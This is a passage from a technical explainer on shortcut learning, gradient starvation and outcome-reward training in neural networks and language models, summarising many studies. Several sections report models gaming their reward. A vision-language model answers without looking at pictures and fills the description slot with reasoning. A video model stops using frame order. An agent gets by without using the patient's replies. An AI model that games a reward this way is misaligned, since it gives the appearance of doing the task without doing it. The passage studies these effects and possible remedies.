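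A shortcut that is sometimes wrong leaves part of the signal intact. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, considered a network that has learned to rely on a shortcut that agrees with the label in a proportion $\lambda$ of examples. If its confidence matches the shortcut's reliability, the pull is $1-\lambda$ on each ordinary example and $\lambda$ on each exception. The average is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with 0.5 at the start, so the signal for the core feature falls to

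$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

of its normal size. That is 19% if the shortcut is right 95% of the time, 4% if it is right 99% of the time, and nothing if it is always right.

None of this determines which cue the network learns first, because the pull of an example multiplies the gradients for all cues equally. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a simple model learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if the shortcut's strength, multiplied by $2\alpha-1$, exceeds the core feature's strength, where $\alpha$ is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. A shortcut that agrees 80% of the time would have to be more than about 1.67 times as strong as the core feature.

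### A small shift in the data

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated starvation with two classes of points in a plane. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two versions of the data. In the first, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. For the second, they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate.

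After the shift, the horizontal coordinate was enough to bring the training loss close to zero, but the boundary ran so close to some of the points that a small disturbance could change the answer. Longer training, a different architecture, a different optimiser and several standard ways of discouraging overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary. A penalty on the square of the network's score, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling, did restore it. The penalty stops the score from growing so large that the training gradient disappears.

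### When the easy cue is also the worse one

In the shifted data, the vertical coordinate no longer helped much with the objective. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that a network can rely on an easy cue even when the objective favours a harder one. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard one, which requires working out whether exactly one of two things is true. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, while Hermann and Lampinen varied the easy feature's reliability from 50% to 100%.

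They measured how much a network relied on each feature by testing it on data in which the other feature was uninformative. The network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature was right only 80% of the time. They then trained decoders to read both features from the last hidden layer. The decoders could read the easy feature fairly well even when it didn't predict the label, but they could read the hard one reliably only when the network was using it. Non-linear decoders did little better. So in this case the network had failed to represent the hard feature, rather than representing it and giving it a low weight.

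Experiments with pictures showed a similar preference. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the trained network represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. Some layers held less information about shape than they had before training. The network also favoured shape over texture. This order matched how easily decoders could read the three features from an untrained network, which suggests that a check that takes little compute could reveal before training which cue the network is likely to favour.

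Recent work suggests that the outcome also depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule $p$ that minimises

$$L(p)+N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is how many extra bits per example the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while the core rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper up to 5,000 examples, and the core rule is cheaper after that. In experiments with handwritten digits to which Marty and colleagues had added colours and watermarks, networks moved between cues in the way the theory predicted. The theory also implies that too much data can do harm, because it can make a complicated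 but unreliable cue, such as a bank of watermarks, worth learning.

More data may not help if the number of training steps is fixed. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found that giving a transformer more distinct examples could lower its accuracy, because it then learned too slowly to finish in time. The effect shrank when Paren increased the number of steps along with the data. The transformers coped well with noise but struggled with complex features, even predictive ones, whereas plain layered networks showed the opposite pattern. This comparison is less reliable because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. But *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also found that the preference for simple functions depends on design choices, particularly the network's activation functions.

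### The neglected feature is often still there

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, challenged the idea that networks fail to learn the features they neglect. They used the bird photographs and measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background that the network classified least accurately. After ordinary training, this accuracy was 73.8%. It rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test photographs with plain grey, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced photographs. A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds scored 38.4% when tested with backgrounds and 94% without them.

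If the network represents the bird but relies too much on the background, changing the weights in the last layer should be enough to fix the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced that layer with a new one, trained on a small set of examples in which every group was equally common, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The table shows their results on two image tasks and two text tasks, with BERT used for the text tasks.

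| Task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

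Average accuracy fell in every task, because the shortcut does help on data that resembles the training set.

The bird network had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may have learned there what birds look like. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks trained from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise. If the shortcut failed in even 1% of training pictures, a new last layer could identify the bottom half nearly as well as a network trained on that half alone.

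In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain reports that retraining a network's last layer helped even when the new examples were as unbalanced as the old ones. They varied the balance of both sets and found that retraining gave significant gains only if the new set was better balanced. Some earlier methods had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong. So the network may contain the information it needs, but someone still has to supply examples that show which information to use.

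### When retraining fails

Kirichenko and colleagues found an exception in their own experiments, when the digit always matched the label and the bottom half of the image showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit. A new last layer could not recover the core feature well in this case. This agrees with the formula from Qiu and colleagues, in which the remaining signal is zero when a shortcut always matches the label.

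When the shortcut has exceptions, the formula implies a delay in learning the core feature. Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with an unlimited supply of fresh examples, and the networks eventually learned the core feature even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. Separate groups of neurons encoded the two features, and retraining worked by reducing the weights on the shortcut's group. With limited data, the delay led to worse results. The neurons that had learned the shortcut also kept encoding it, so a network with few spare neurons might never learn the core feature.

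This may help reconcile Kirichenko's results with those of Hermann and Lampinen, whose networks lost the hard feature even though the easy one had many exceptions. They trained on only 256 examples. If the easy feature is wrong in 20% of them, about 51 are exceptions, few enough for a network to memorise one by one.

Noise in the core feature is another problem. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a linear network that sees two noisy indications of the label, one from each feature. The lowest training loss comes from giving the core feature a share

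$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

of the weight, where $\eta_{\text{core}}$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}$ are the sizes of the noise in the core feature and the shortcut. If the core noise is three times as large, $\alpha$ is 0.1. A network with a narrow representation may then store the two features mixed together in those proportions. A new last layer can amplify the faint core feature, but it amplifies the shortcut with it.

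Ye and colleagues proved that if the core feature is less noisy than the shortcut, the error after long training and then retraining is at most about twice the best achievable. The error can be much larger if the core feature is noisier. In their experiments with two-part pictures, ordinary training in the noisier case left the network with worse features for retraining than it had started with. The bird photographs are a favourable case, because Ye and colleagues put their core noise at 0% and their shortcut noise at 5%. Retraining may work less well on tasks where experts often disagree about the right label.

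### Does starvation explain every shortcut?

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that a learner can rely on a shortcut even when another input predicts the label perfectly. They built a task with 300 input numbers. One is the label itself, so a learner could get everything right by copying it. Another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large. The remaining 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples until its loss was around $10^{-9}$, then tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model's accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

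Puli and colleagues explain the preference by where training ends up, not by which cue the model learns first. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 using the smallest possible weights. The input that carries the label needs a weight of 1 to do this, while the shortcut needs only 0.1. The shortcut is wrong on about 100 examples, but the model can fit those individually using the 298 noise inputs. They proved that, with a strong enough shortcut and enough noise, combining the two needs smaller weights overall than relying mainly on the label.

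The theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues doesn't cover this task, because the data violate one of its assumptions, but spectral decoupling still works here. Puli and colleagues attribute this to its encouraging equal margins on all examples, which a model can achieve in this task only by using the label. They also tested three other losses with the same property. On the birds, hair and toxic-comment tasks, all four losses improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, even when nobody had marked which examples were exceptions. On the birds task, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.7%.

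The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on whether longer training helps. It should help if a shortcut only delays learning of the core feature, but it won't remove the shortcut if the max-margin solution itself depends on it. The linear model still relied on the shortcut after 50,000 passes through the data. Neither problem destroys information here, because the label remains available as an input throughout.

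### Missing or unused in language models

The clearest recent evidence of starvation in language models shows a delay. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, use "starvation" for a related effect involving attention weights, which sum to 1. If a transformer scores a punctuation mark 5 points above the relevant word, the word's weight is about 0.7%. The gradient that could raise the word's score shrinks in proportion to that weight.

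Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on simple computer code, in which it had to find where the program had defined a variable. Its attention first settled on symbols such as "=" and only later moved to the variables, at which point accuracy rose quickly. The move came earlier when they blocked gradients from the symbols or removed the symbols from the data. This intervention is stronger evidence than their observations of Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training, where the learning signal for such links was near zero at first and rose steadily after 20,000 steps. The Pythia results fit their account but don't rule out other causes. (Reward training, which usually comes later, can create shortcuts of its own.)

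Language models can also represent an answer without giving it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that was asked whether 1,200 logical conclusions were valid. It answered "yes" every time, though half were invalid. A probe of its internal state scored 0.96 at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones, where chance is 0.5. The model's decision threshold was badly placed, and adjusting one number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. So a gap between what a model represents and what it outputs is not by itself evidence of starvation.

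Probes can also mislead by taking shortcuts. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified what capabilities a request called for with 94% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right 68% of the time. But a classifier that saw only which words the request contained reached 83%. On requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to 60% and the word-based classifier to 39%. This suggests the model represented more than vocabulary, but less than the 94% implies. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), probes scored 100% on parts of diagrams by reading the local colour without identifying which object the question was about.

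Starvation acts at the last of the four places where a fact can drop out, because the learner receives the example but its parameters barely change. For image and text classifiers, the evidence mostly suggests that the network learns to represent the neglected feature but doesn't use it, at least if the shortcut has exceptions and the network has enough capacity, data and training time. The network may not represent the feature at all if the shortcut is always right and the core feature is much harder to learn, or if data are scarce. For large language models, it is less clear which outcome is more common, because few studies have controlled both cues during training.

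Training a new last layer can make a network use a feature it has learned but ignored, but a feature it never learned requires further training on examples that need it. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes a way to find such examples for language models. The method briefly trains a small model, classifies examples as easy if their loss falls early, and then repeats or rephrases the rest when training the larger model.

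## How can reward training make a language model neglect evidence?

A language model trained on an outcome reward can learn to neglect evidence, because the reward depends on the final answer and not on whether the model used the evidence to reach it. Similarly, a classifier trained on labelled photographs of birds may learn to rely on the background instead of the bird.

Suppose a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, has to name the colour of a banana in a photograph. "Yellow" earns the same reward whether the model used the photograph or relied on what bananas usually look like. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, and the model is right 70% of the time when it guesses from the question alone and 80% when it looks, then looking earns an average of 0.1 more per question. But a model that reads pictures badly might be right only 65% of the time when it looks.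 Reward training will then strengthen guessing, because it earns more, even though a model that read pictures better could have found the answer in the photograph.

When a model is bad at using some evidence, that evidence can look worthless. This can happen with evidence the model is given, such as a picture, and with evidence it has to ask for.

### Answering without looking

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on 272,600 questions about photographs, charts and documents. They used GRPO, the algorithm from the puzzle experiment, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. They report that the model often learned to ignore the picture and answer from patterns in the wording of the question.

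The model's reasoning also became short and uninformative. In one example, a chart listed the number of boxes in each shipment, and the question was how many shipments had exactly 56. The model wrote one sentence saying it needed to look for 56 in the chart, then answered 1, when the correct answer was 0. Training hardly changed its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures (61.5 before and 61.8 after), but lowered its score on MMBench, a more general test, from 82.1 to 78.6.

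These results are consistent with the model ignoring the pictures, but they don't establish that it did, because a model could also look at a chart, misread it and write one sentence about it. To tell which happened, we would have to change the picture and see whether the answer changed.

Xia and colleagues tried to solve the problem by making the model describe the picture before reasoning about it. The language part of the model then tries to answer the question from the description, without the picture. If the answer is correct, the description earns an extra reward of 0.1. This method raised the MathVista score to 69.4 and the MMBench score to 84.1. In a smaller experiment on charts, requiring a description raised the MathVista score from 59.0 to 62.6, and adding the extra reward raised it to 64.6.

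The new reward is also a proxy, and it created a new shortcut. Training usually penalizes the model for moving too far from its original version. When Xia and colleagues made this penalty small, the model learned to put a short piece of reasoning where the description belonged and to leave the reasoning section empty. With the penalty at its usual size, the output became long and meaningless partway through training. Starting with the usual penalty and gradually reducing it avoided both problems. Without that schedule, the method scored at most 60.9 on MathVista, slightly below the original model, so the descriptions alone do not explain the method's success.

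### When does a model stop using a video?

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tested directly whether changing the evidence changed the answer. The model was Qwen3-VL-8B, trained with a GRPO-style method to answer questions about videos. At intervals during training, Xu gave it 640 five-option multiple-choice questions from a different collection, about the order or progress of events. It answered each question twice, once with the original video and once with the frames in random order. Xu's "visual-hacking score" is the proportion of answers that stayed the same.

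For about the first 16 training steps, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78. It then rose sharply, mostly between steps 16 and 24, and levelled off at about 0.91. A second run with a different random seed gave almost the same curve. The sharp rise looks more like the model quickly adopting a new way of answering than gradually using the order of events less.

Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that did not depend on the order of the frames. The reward became

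$$r=0.9a+0.1f-\lambda h,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and shuffling the frames leaves it unchanged. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the score levelled off at 0.91. It levelled off at 0.67 with a penalty of 1 and at 0.48 with a penalty of 2.

Xu concludes that a model can learn to stop using the video and that a suitable penalty can reverse this, but the first claim needs some qualification. About three quarters of the answers were already unaffected by shuffling the frames before the rise, so most of the insensitivity did not come from the later training. Shuffling also leaves each frame intact, so the test measures whether the model uses the order of events, and a model that fails it may still be using the images. For example, if a question asks what a child did after falling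 over, and only one of the five options appears anywhere in the video, a careful viewer could answer correctly with the frames in any order.

The penalty also lowered the model's accuracy on the original videos, from 0.82 with no penalty to 0.61 with a penalty of 1 and 0.55 with a penalty of 2. Xu interprets this to mean that the shortcut had inflated the original accuracy, and that the penalty removed the inflation and left answers that depended on the video. We can check this by using Xu's averages to split the answers into four groups.

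| Penalty | Correct, unchanged by shuffling | Correct, changed by shuffling | Wrong, unchanged by shuffling | Wrong, changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 4% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 47% | 14% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 38% | 17% | 10% | 35% |

Correct answers that changed when the frames were shuffled rose from 4% to 17%, but wrong answers that changed rose from 5% to 35%. The share of changed answers that were originally correct therefore fell from about 44% to 33%. It should have risen if the model had mainly learned to follow the order of events. Much of the drop in the visual-hacking score seems to come from less stable answers rather than closer attention to the video.

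The reward formula may explain this. With a penalty of 1, a correct and well-formatted answer earns $0.9+0.1-1=0$ if shuffling leaves it unchanged, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. So if a question does not depend on frame order, the model earns more by getting it wrong than by reliably getting it right. Independent random guesses on the original and shuffled versions of a five-option question would earn 0.24 on average. With a penalty of 2, a reliable correct answer earns −1, and random guessing earns 0.20 on average. A fairer penalty would apply only to questions for which shuffling should change the answer.

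### Does it matter when the penalty starts?

Xu also took saved copies of the unpenalised model from before, during and after the sharp rise, and trained each for another 50 steps with a penalty of 1. The copy from before the rise finished with a score of 0.60, and the copy from the middle finished at 0.74–0.78. The copy from after the rise stayed between 0.78 and 0.88. The same penalty had less effect once the model had learned to answer without using frame order.

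GRPO may be part of the explanation. The penalty needs variation between attempts at a question, and the settled model probably produces less of it. Once every attempt is correct and unaffected by shuffling, the penalty cannot change the parameters, just as the puzzle model learned nothing when all its attempts failed. Xu did not test this explanation, but if correct, it would be a clear case of selective filtering, because the model's current behaviour determines whether the new signal can correct it.

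But the evidence that early intervention works better is weak. Each condition had one run, and the late copy started with a higher score and had only 50 steps to improve. In the 150-step run with a penalty of 1, the score still climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. So a model can recover from the shortcut after acquiring it, but the initial climb is hard to reconcile with the idea that starting the penalty early prevents the shortcut. Xu describes the work as a detailed case study of one model and leaves open whether larger models or other designs would behave the same way.

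### Rewarding the model for looking

One way to try to stop a model neglecting a picture is to reward it for paying more attention to the picture. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with this approach. They measured how much of the model's attention weight fell on the picture while it reasoned, and added that amount to the reward. The average score on six tests was 51.8, compared with 51.6 for ordinary GRPO. This fits the earlier evidence that a large attention weight doesn't guarantee an effect on the answer.

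Tian and colleagues' own method worked better. GPT-5 wrote 20 short claims about each picture, such as that the letter A is at the top of a triangle, without seeing the question the model would have to answer. Half of the claims were false. During training, the researchers cut off the model's reasoning at random points and asked it whether one of the claims was true. The model earned extra reward for correct judgements only if its final answer was also right. This raised the average score to 56.0.

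The method helped most when the model had to look at the picture to judge the claims. In smaller experiments with 5,000 training examples, it averaged 52.5, compared with 49.0 for ordinary GRPO. The average was only 49.8 when the claims tested general knowledge or logic instead of visual details, and 50.6 when they were so closely related to the question that the model might be able to judge them from its earlier reasoning. Adding the claims to the training data as extra questions also did little. These results make it more likely that the improvement came from using the picture during reasoning, not just from more practice.

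Even with the new reward, the model's ability to judge the claims fell sharply near the start of training and then recovered, which fits Xu's finding that neglect can develop early. Tian and colleagues suggest that the model temporarily disregarded visual information because the rewards for accuracy and format dominated at first.

Rewards based on attention weights can be more useful if they specify what the model should attend to. In *Do MLLMs Really See It*, Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026) used pictures with the relevant object already marked. Their reward compared the average attention on that object with the average attention on the whole picture. It was zero if the two averages were equal and 0.6 if the object's was twice as high. They measured attention only at the 30% of words or word fragments about which the model was most uncertain. Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on nine tests rose from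 59.64 before this training to 65.70 after it, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from other effects of further training.

Ou and colleagues also tested whether attention to the relevant region affected the answers. When they set the attention weights on that region to zero in 100 examples, accuracy fell from 14% to 3%. The test was small and accuracy was already low, but the result provides causal evidence, which a correlation between attention and accuracy could not.

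*Faithful-MR1* (2026) hides the relevant region of a picture and finds the words in the model's response whose probabilities change. It rewards correct answers in which the model's attention weights on the picture are much higher at those words than at others. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 51.3 on seven tests, compared with 47.9 after ordinary GRPO. The method also includes an earlier stage that trains attention on marked regions, so the attention reward does not account for all of the gain.

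These results are compatible with Tian's failure to improve the model by rewarding attention to the whole picture. Both successful methods need a person or another program to mark which part of each picture matters, so the new reward contains information about the intended objective that the original reward lacked.

### Evidence the model has to ask for

A model that works as an agent often has to ask questions, search for documents or run tests to get the evidence it needs for an answer. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examines how an outcome reward affects how the model gathers this evidence.

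One task is a medical exercise called MediQ. The model reads a short description of a patient and a medical question with four possible answers. It gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. It then alternates between questioning the patient, played by another language model, and revising its scores, for up to eight turns. At the end, the model receives a reward of 1 if it chooses the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

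This requires both action selection, which is choosing questions that will bring in useful information, and belief tracking, which is revising the scores correctly based on the replies. Zou and colleagues use "information self-locking" to describe both skills staying weak because weakness in each hides the value of the other.

For example, suppose the model asks what medicines the patient takes, and he answers that he has been taking isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, for six months. If the model hasn't learned to revise its scores, its final answer will be the same as if it had not asked. The good question then doesn't increase the reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. If the model instead keeps asking questions the patient can't answer, it gets no information from which to learn how to revise its scores.

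A simple calculation shows how this weakens the training signal. Let $p$ be the chance that the model asks a useful question, and $q$ the chance that it uses the reply correctly. Suppose it finds the right diagnosis 90% of the time if it does both and 40% of the time otherwise. Its average reward is

$$J=0.4+0.5pq.$$

The reward rises at a rate of $0.5q$ as the questions improve and $0.5p$ as the use of replies improves. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.8, each rate is 0.4. If both are 0.1, each rate is 0.05, so the weaker model gets an eighth of the incentive to improve even though it has more to learn.

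### How slow is the escape?

Zou and colleagues prove a more general result. They measure the quality of the model's questions, $I$, by how much the replies would raise an ideal reasoner's confidence in the correct answer. They measure belief tracking, $C$, by adding up every increase in the model's own confidence in that answer. If both are low, and some further assumptions hold, a training step of size $\eta$ can improve them by at most

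$$\Delta I\le\eta\,\alpha\,C,\qquad \Delta C\le\eta\,(\beta_I I+\beta_C C),$$

apart from terms that become negligible as the step gets smaller. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ depend on the problem.

How quickly the model's questions can improve depends only on its belief tracking, so if it cannot use replies, it has almost no incentive to ask better questions. Belief tracking can improve a little even if the questions don't, because the model can learn to make better use of the information it already gets. This would explain why belief tracking might improve early in training and then stall.

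The theorem shows that escape is slow, not that it is impossible. If the higher of the two skills starts at $I_0$ and must reach a threshold $\varepsilon$, the model needs at least roughly

$$\frac{1}{\eta m}\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{I_0}$$

training steps, where $m$ is the larger of $\alpha$ and $\beta_I+\beta_C$. For example, if $\eta m$ is 0.01, a model that starts at a tenth of the threshold needs at least 230 steps, and one that starts at a hundredth needs at least 460. These are minimum times, and actual training could take much longer or even make the skills worse.

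The theorem also assumes part of what it is meant to explain. One of its conditions is that the model's average progress in a single turn cannot exceed a fixed multiple of its overall belief-tracking ability. This is plausible, but it means that the theorem mainly makes the proposed mechanism precise. The experiments have to test whether the mechanism operates in real models.

### What happens when the patient says nothing

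Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MediQ and on a task where it had to work out someone's taste in films by asking them to compare pairs of films. The reward rose during training, but the model's questions became no more informative, and sometimes less. Belief tracking improved only slightly.

One experiment tested whether poor belief tracking was hiding the value of good questions. It kept the questions and replies the same and replaced only the model's method of revising beliefs, with either a hand-written rule or a stronger model. The informativeness of the questions then correlated much more strongly with the final reward, which supports the proposed mechanism.

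They also replaced every reply from the patient in MediQ with "Unknown". This lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 10.75 points, from 41.25% to 30.50%, and the trained model's by only 5.5 points, from 61.00% to 55.50%. The trained model did better without the replies than the untrained model did with them. Training raised accuracy by 25 points when every reply was "Unknown" and by about 20 points when the patient answered normally, so the improvement did not depend on learning to use the replies.

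Over the same training, a measure of belief consistency rose from 78.7 to 92.8, meaning the model became more likely to keep its original judgement. Zou and colleagues call this more "stubborn" updating.

Both findings also have a more favourable interpretation. Training may have taught the model to get more out of the initial description, so that it needed the patient's replies less and had fewer reasons to revise its first judgement. An expert can also be consistent because the first judgement is usually right. The "Unknown" test shows that the replies mattered less after training, but not how much they should have mattered.

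The size of the effect is also uncertain. The accuracy of 61.00% after training differs from the 50.50% reported in the main results for ordinary training of the same model on MediQ. Zou and colleagues do not explain the difference. The experiment that replaced the belief updates is therefore better evidence of self-locking than the exact change in the "Unknown" test.

### Giving good questions the credit

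Zou and colleagues propose a remedy called advantage reweighting (AREW). An advantage is a number that determines whether training makes a choice more or less likely. With an outcome reward, a good question in a failed consultation can get a negative advantage because the final diagnosis was wrong. AREW labels individual steps as good or bad and uses the labels to redistribute credit within the attempt.

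In MediQ, a question is labeled good if it isn't a repeat and the patient can answer it, and bad otherwise. A separate label marks whether the model revised its beliefs sensibly, which in most of the tasks means whether it moved closer to the correct answer.

If an attempt has $P$ good steps and $N$ bad ones, AREW adds $\lambda/P$ to the advantage of each good step and subtracts $\lambda/N$ from that of each bad one. Suppose the model asks two good questions, which the patient can answer, and three bad ones, which the patient can't, and then gives the wrong diagnosis. If the ordinary advantage of every question is −0.2 and $\lambda$ is 1, each good question gets $-0.2+0.5=0.3$ and each bad one gets $-0.2-0.33=-0.53$. Training now encourages the good questions even though the diagnosis was wrong. The adjustments add up to zero, so the model does not gain extra credit overall by asking more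 questions.

With AREW, the reward for the whole attempt still depends only on the final answer. Adding a bonus for each good step could instead encourage a model to collect bonuses without solving the task. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on a film task in which the model could ask about three features at a time. Ordinary training scored 18.33, the bonus scored 73.67 and AREW scored 80.33. After they reversed a random 20% of the labels, the bonus scored 32.33 and AREW scored 65.00. On a difficult troubleshooting task, AREW's advantage over the bonus was only 1 to 3 points.

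AREW is still a proxy, because the parameters now depend on the labels as well as the outcome. In the troubleshooting tasks, a question is labeled good if the user answers "yes", neutral if the answer is "no", and bad if the user doesn't know. But "no" can be as informative as "yes", since it may rule out a possible fault. These labels could therefore train a model to ask questions that are likely to confirm its current diagnosis.

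### Results on nine tasks

The table compares ordinary training, which uses an algorithm called PPO, with AREW on seven tasks for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In these results, AREW labels both questions and belief updates.

| Task | Qwen, ordinary → AREW | Llama, ordinary → AREW |
|---|---|---|
| Film preferences, 2 features at a time | 24.00 → 49.33 | 27.33 → 54.67 |
| Film preferences, 3 features at a time | 18.33 → 80.33 | 11.00 → 77.67 |
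| Film preferences, all 8 features | 30.52 → 47.89 | 55.21 → 61.28 |
| Film preferences, all 6 features | 32.03 → 44.47 | 6.00 → 54.65 |
| Medical diagnosis (MediQ) | 50.50 → 61.25 | 63.50 → 70.75 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.33 → 41.00 | 24.33 → 44.33 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.33 → 42.33 | 31.00 → 49.00 |

AREW improved the score in every case. Part of the gain may come from giving the model more information during training, because most of the labels for belief updates use the correct answer. But labelling only the questions also improved every score, raising the MediQ scores to 57.25 for Qwen and 71.75 for Llama. These question labels depend only on whether the patient could answer and whether the model had already asked the question, so these gains are better evidence that ordinary training had failed to credit useful questions.

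The remaining two tasks came from a test in which an agent solves problems with a customer's phone service. In one version, the agent worked alone, and AREW raised the reward and greatly reduced errors in using tools. In the other, the agent could use its own tools or tell a simulated customer what to do. Under ordinary training, the agent increasingly told the customer to carry out repairs, which solved some problems but gave it less practice at those that required its own tools. AREW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 over the same 70 training steps. This shows how an early success can make a model neglect another approach, but it is weaker evidence about neglected information, since instructing the customer may be sensible.

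It is less clear how much AREW improved the underlying skills. On MediQ, the measure of question quality rose from 0.222 to 0.539, but AREW trains the model on the same labels that this measure uses. When GPT-5 scored the questions on separate criteria, their quality rose only from 0.275 to 0.335. GPT-5's scores for belief tracking rose much more, from 0.355 to 0.666. On the film task with three features, its scores for both skills rose by a large amount.

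The tests with deliberately incorrect labels also suggest that individual results are noisy. In theory, AREW should improve the model's questions if its labels are right more than half the time, with more weight given to the steps that matter most. On the film task with three features, reversing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the labels gave scores of 40.0, 65.0, 31.3, 22.3 and 30.3. The score should not rise when more of the labels are wrong, but it rose twice. Labels reversed half the time contain no information about which steps were good, yet they gave a score well above the 18.33 from ordinary training. Differences of 10 or 20 points on this task may therefore owe a lot to chance, though the rise from 18.33 to 80.33 is much larger.

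When the strength of the adjustment, $\lambda$, was too small, the model improved slowly and remained limited, and when it was too large, training often became unstable and performance eventually collapsed. AREW adjusts an attempt only if it contains at least one good step and one bad step. It can strengthen a useful question only if the model already asks it sometimes.

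## What happens when a learner sees only the results of its own choices?

A model that never asks a useful question cannot find out how much the answer would have helped. Any learner that sees only the results of its own choices has this problem. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it approves the loan, and a language model in reinforcement learning gets rewards only for answers it produces. A mistake about a rejected option can therefore last indefinitely, however much the learner finds out about the options it chooses.

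### A lender that stops too soon

Suppose a lender makes money on a group of borrowers if at least 80% of them repay. In one town the true rate is 85%, but only 15 of the first 20 borrowers repay. The lender's estimate is now 75%, so it stops lending there. It gets no more repayment data from the town, so its estimate never changes. With a true rate of 85%, 15 or fewer of the first 20 borrowers would repay about 17% of the time.

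A lender tends to correct wrong approvals but not wrong rejections. If the true repayment rate is 75% but 17 of the first 20 borrowers repay, the lender keeps lending, and later defaults bring its estimate down.

A learner that sees results only for the people it approves gets what researchers call one-sided feedback. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) studies a greedy learner, which refits its model to the results it has seen and approves everyone whose estimated value is above a cutoff. In the paper's example, 10% of applicants belong to a type that shares no features with anyone else, so results for other people carry no information about this type. If the learner has seen $n$ results for the type, with noise of standard deviation 1, its estimate has a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$. When the type's true value is above the cutoff by at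 most one standard error, the estimate falls below the cutoff at least 16% of the time. The learner then rejects the type in every later round, so it never sees the results that could correct its estimate, and its expected loss keeps growing.

This failure mainly affects applicants who are only slightly worth approving, so each mistake loses little. If an applicant's true value is three standard errors above the cutoff, the chance of a wrong initial rejection is about 0.1%. Small samples make the problem worse, because the standard error is five times as large after 4 loans as after 100. A greedy learner can also do well in practice. Jiang and colleagues mention earlier work on spam filtering in which it beat a method that randomly reversed some rejections.

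Their remedy adds a bonus for uncertainty. The learner approves an applicant with features $x$ if

$$\hat\mu(x)+\rho\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x}>c,$$

where $\hat\mu(x)$ is the estimated value, $c$ is the cutoff, $\rho$ sets the size of the bonus, and the matrix $A$ summarises the features of everyone approved so far. If applicants fall into separate groups, the square root is simply $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of loans the group has received.

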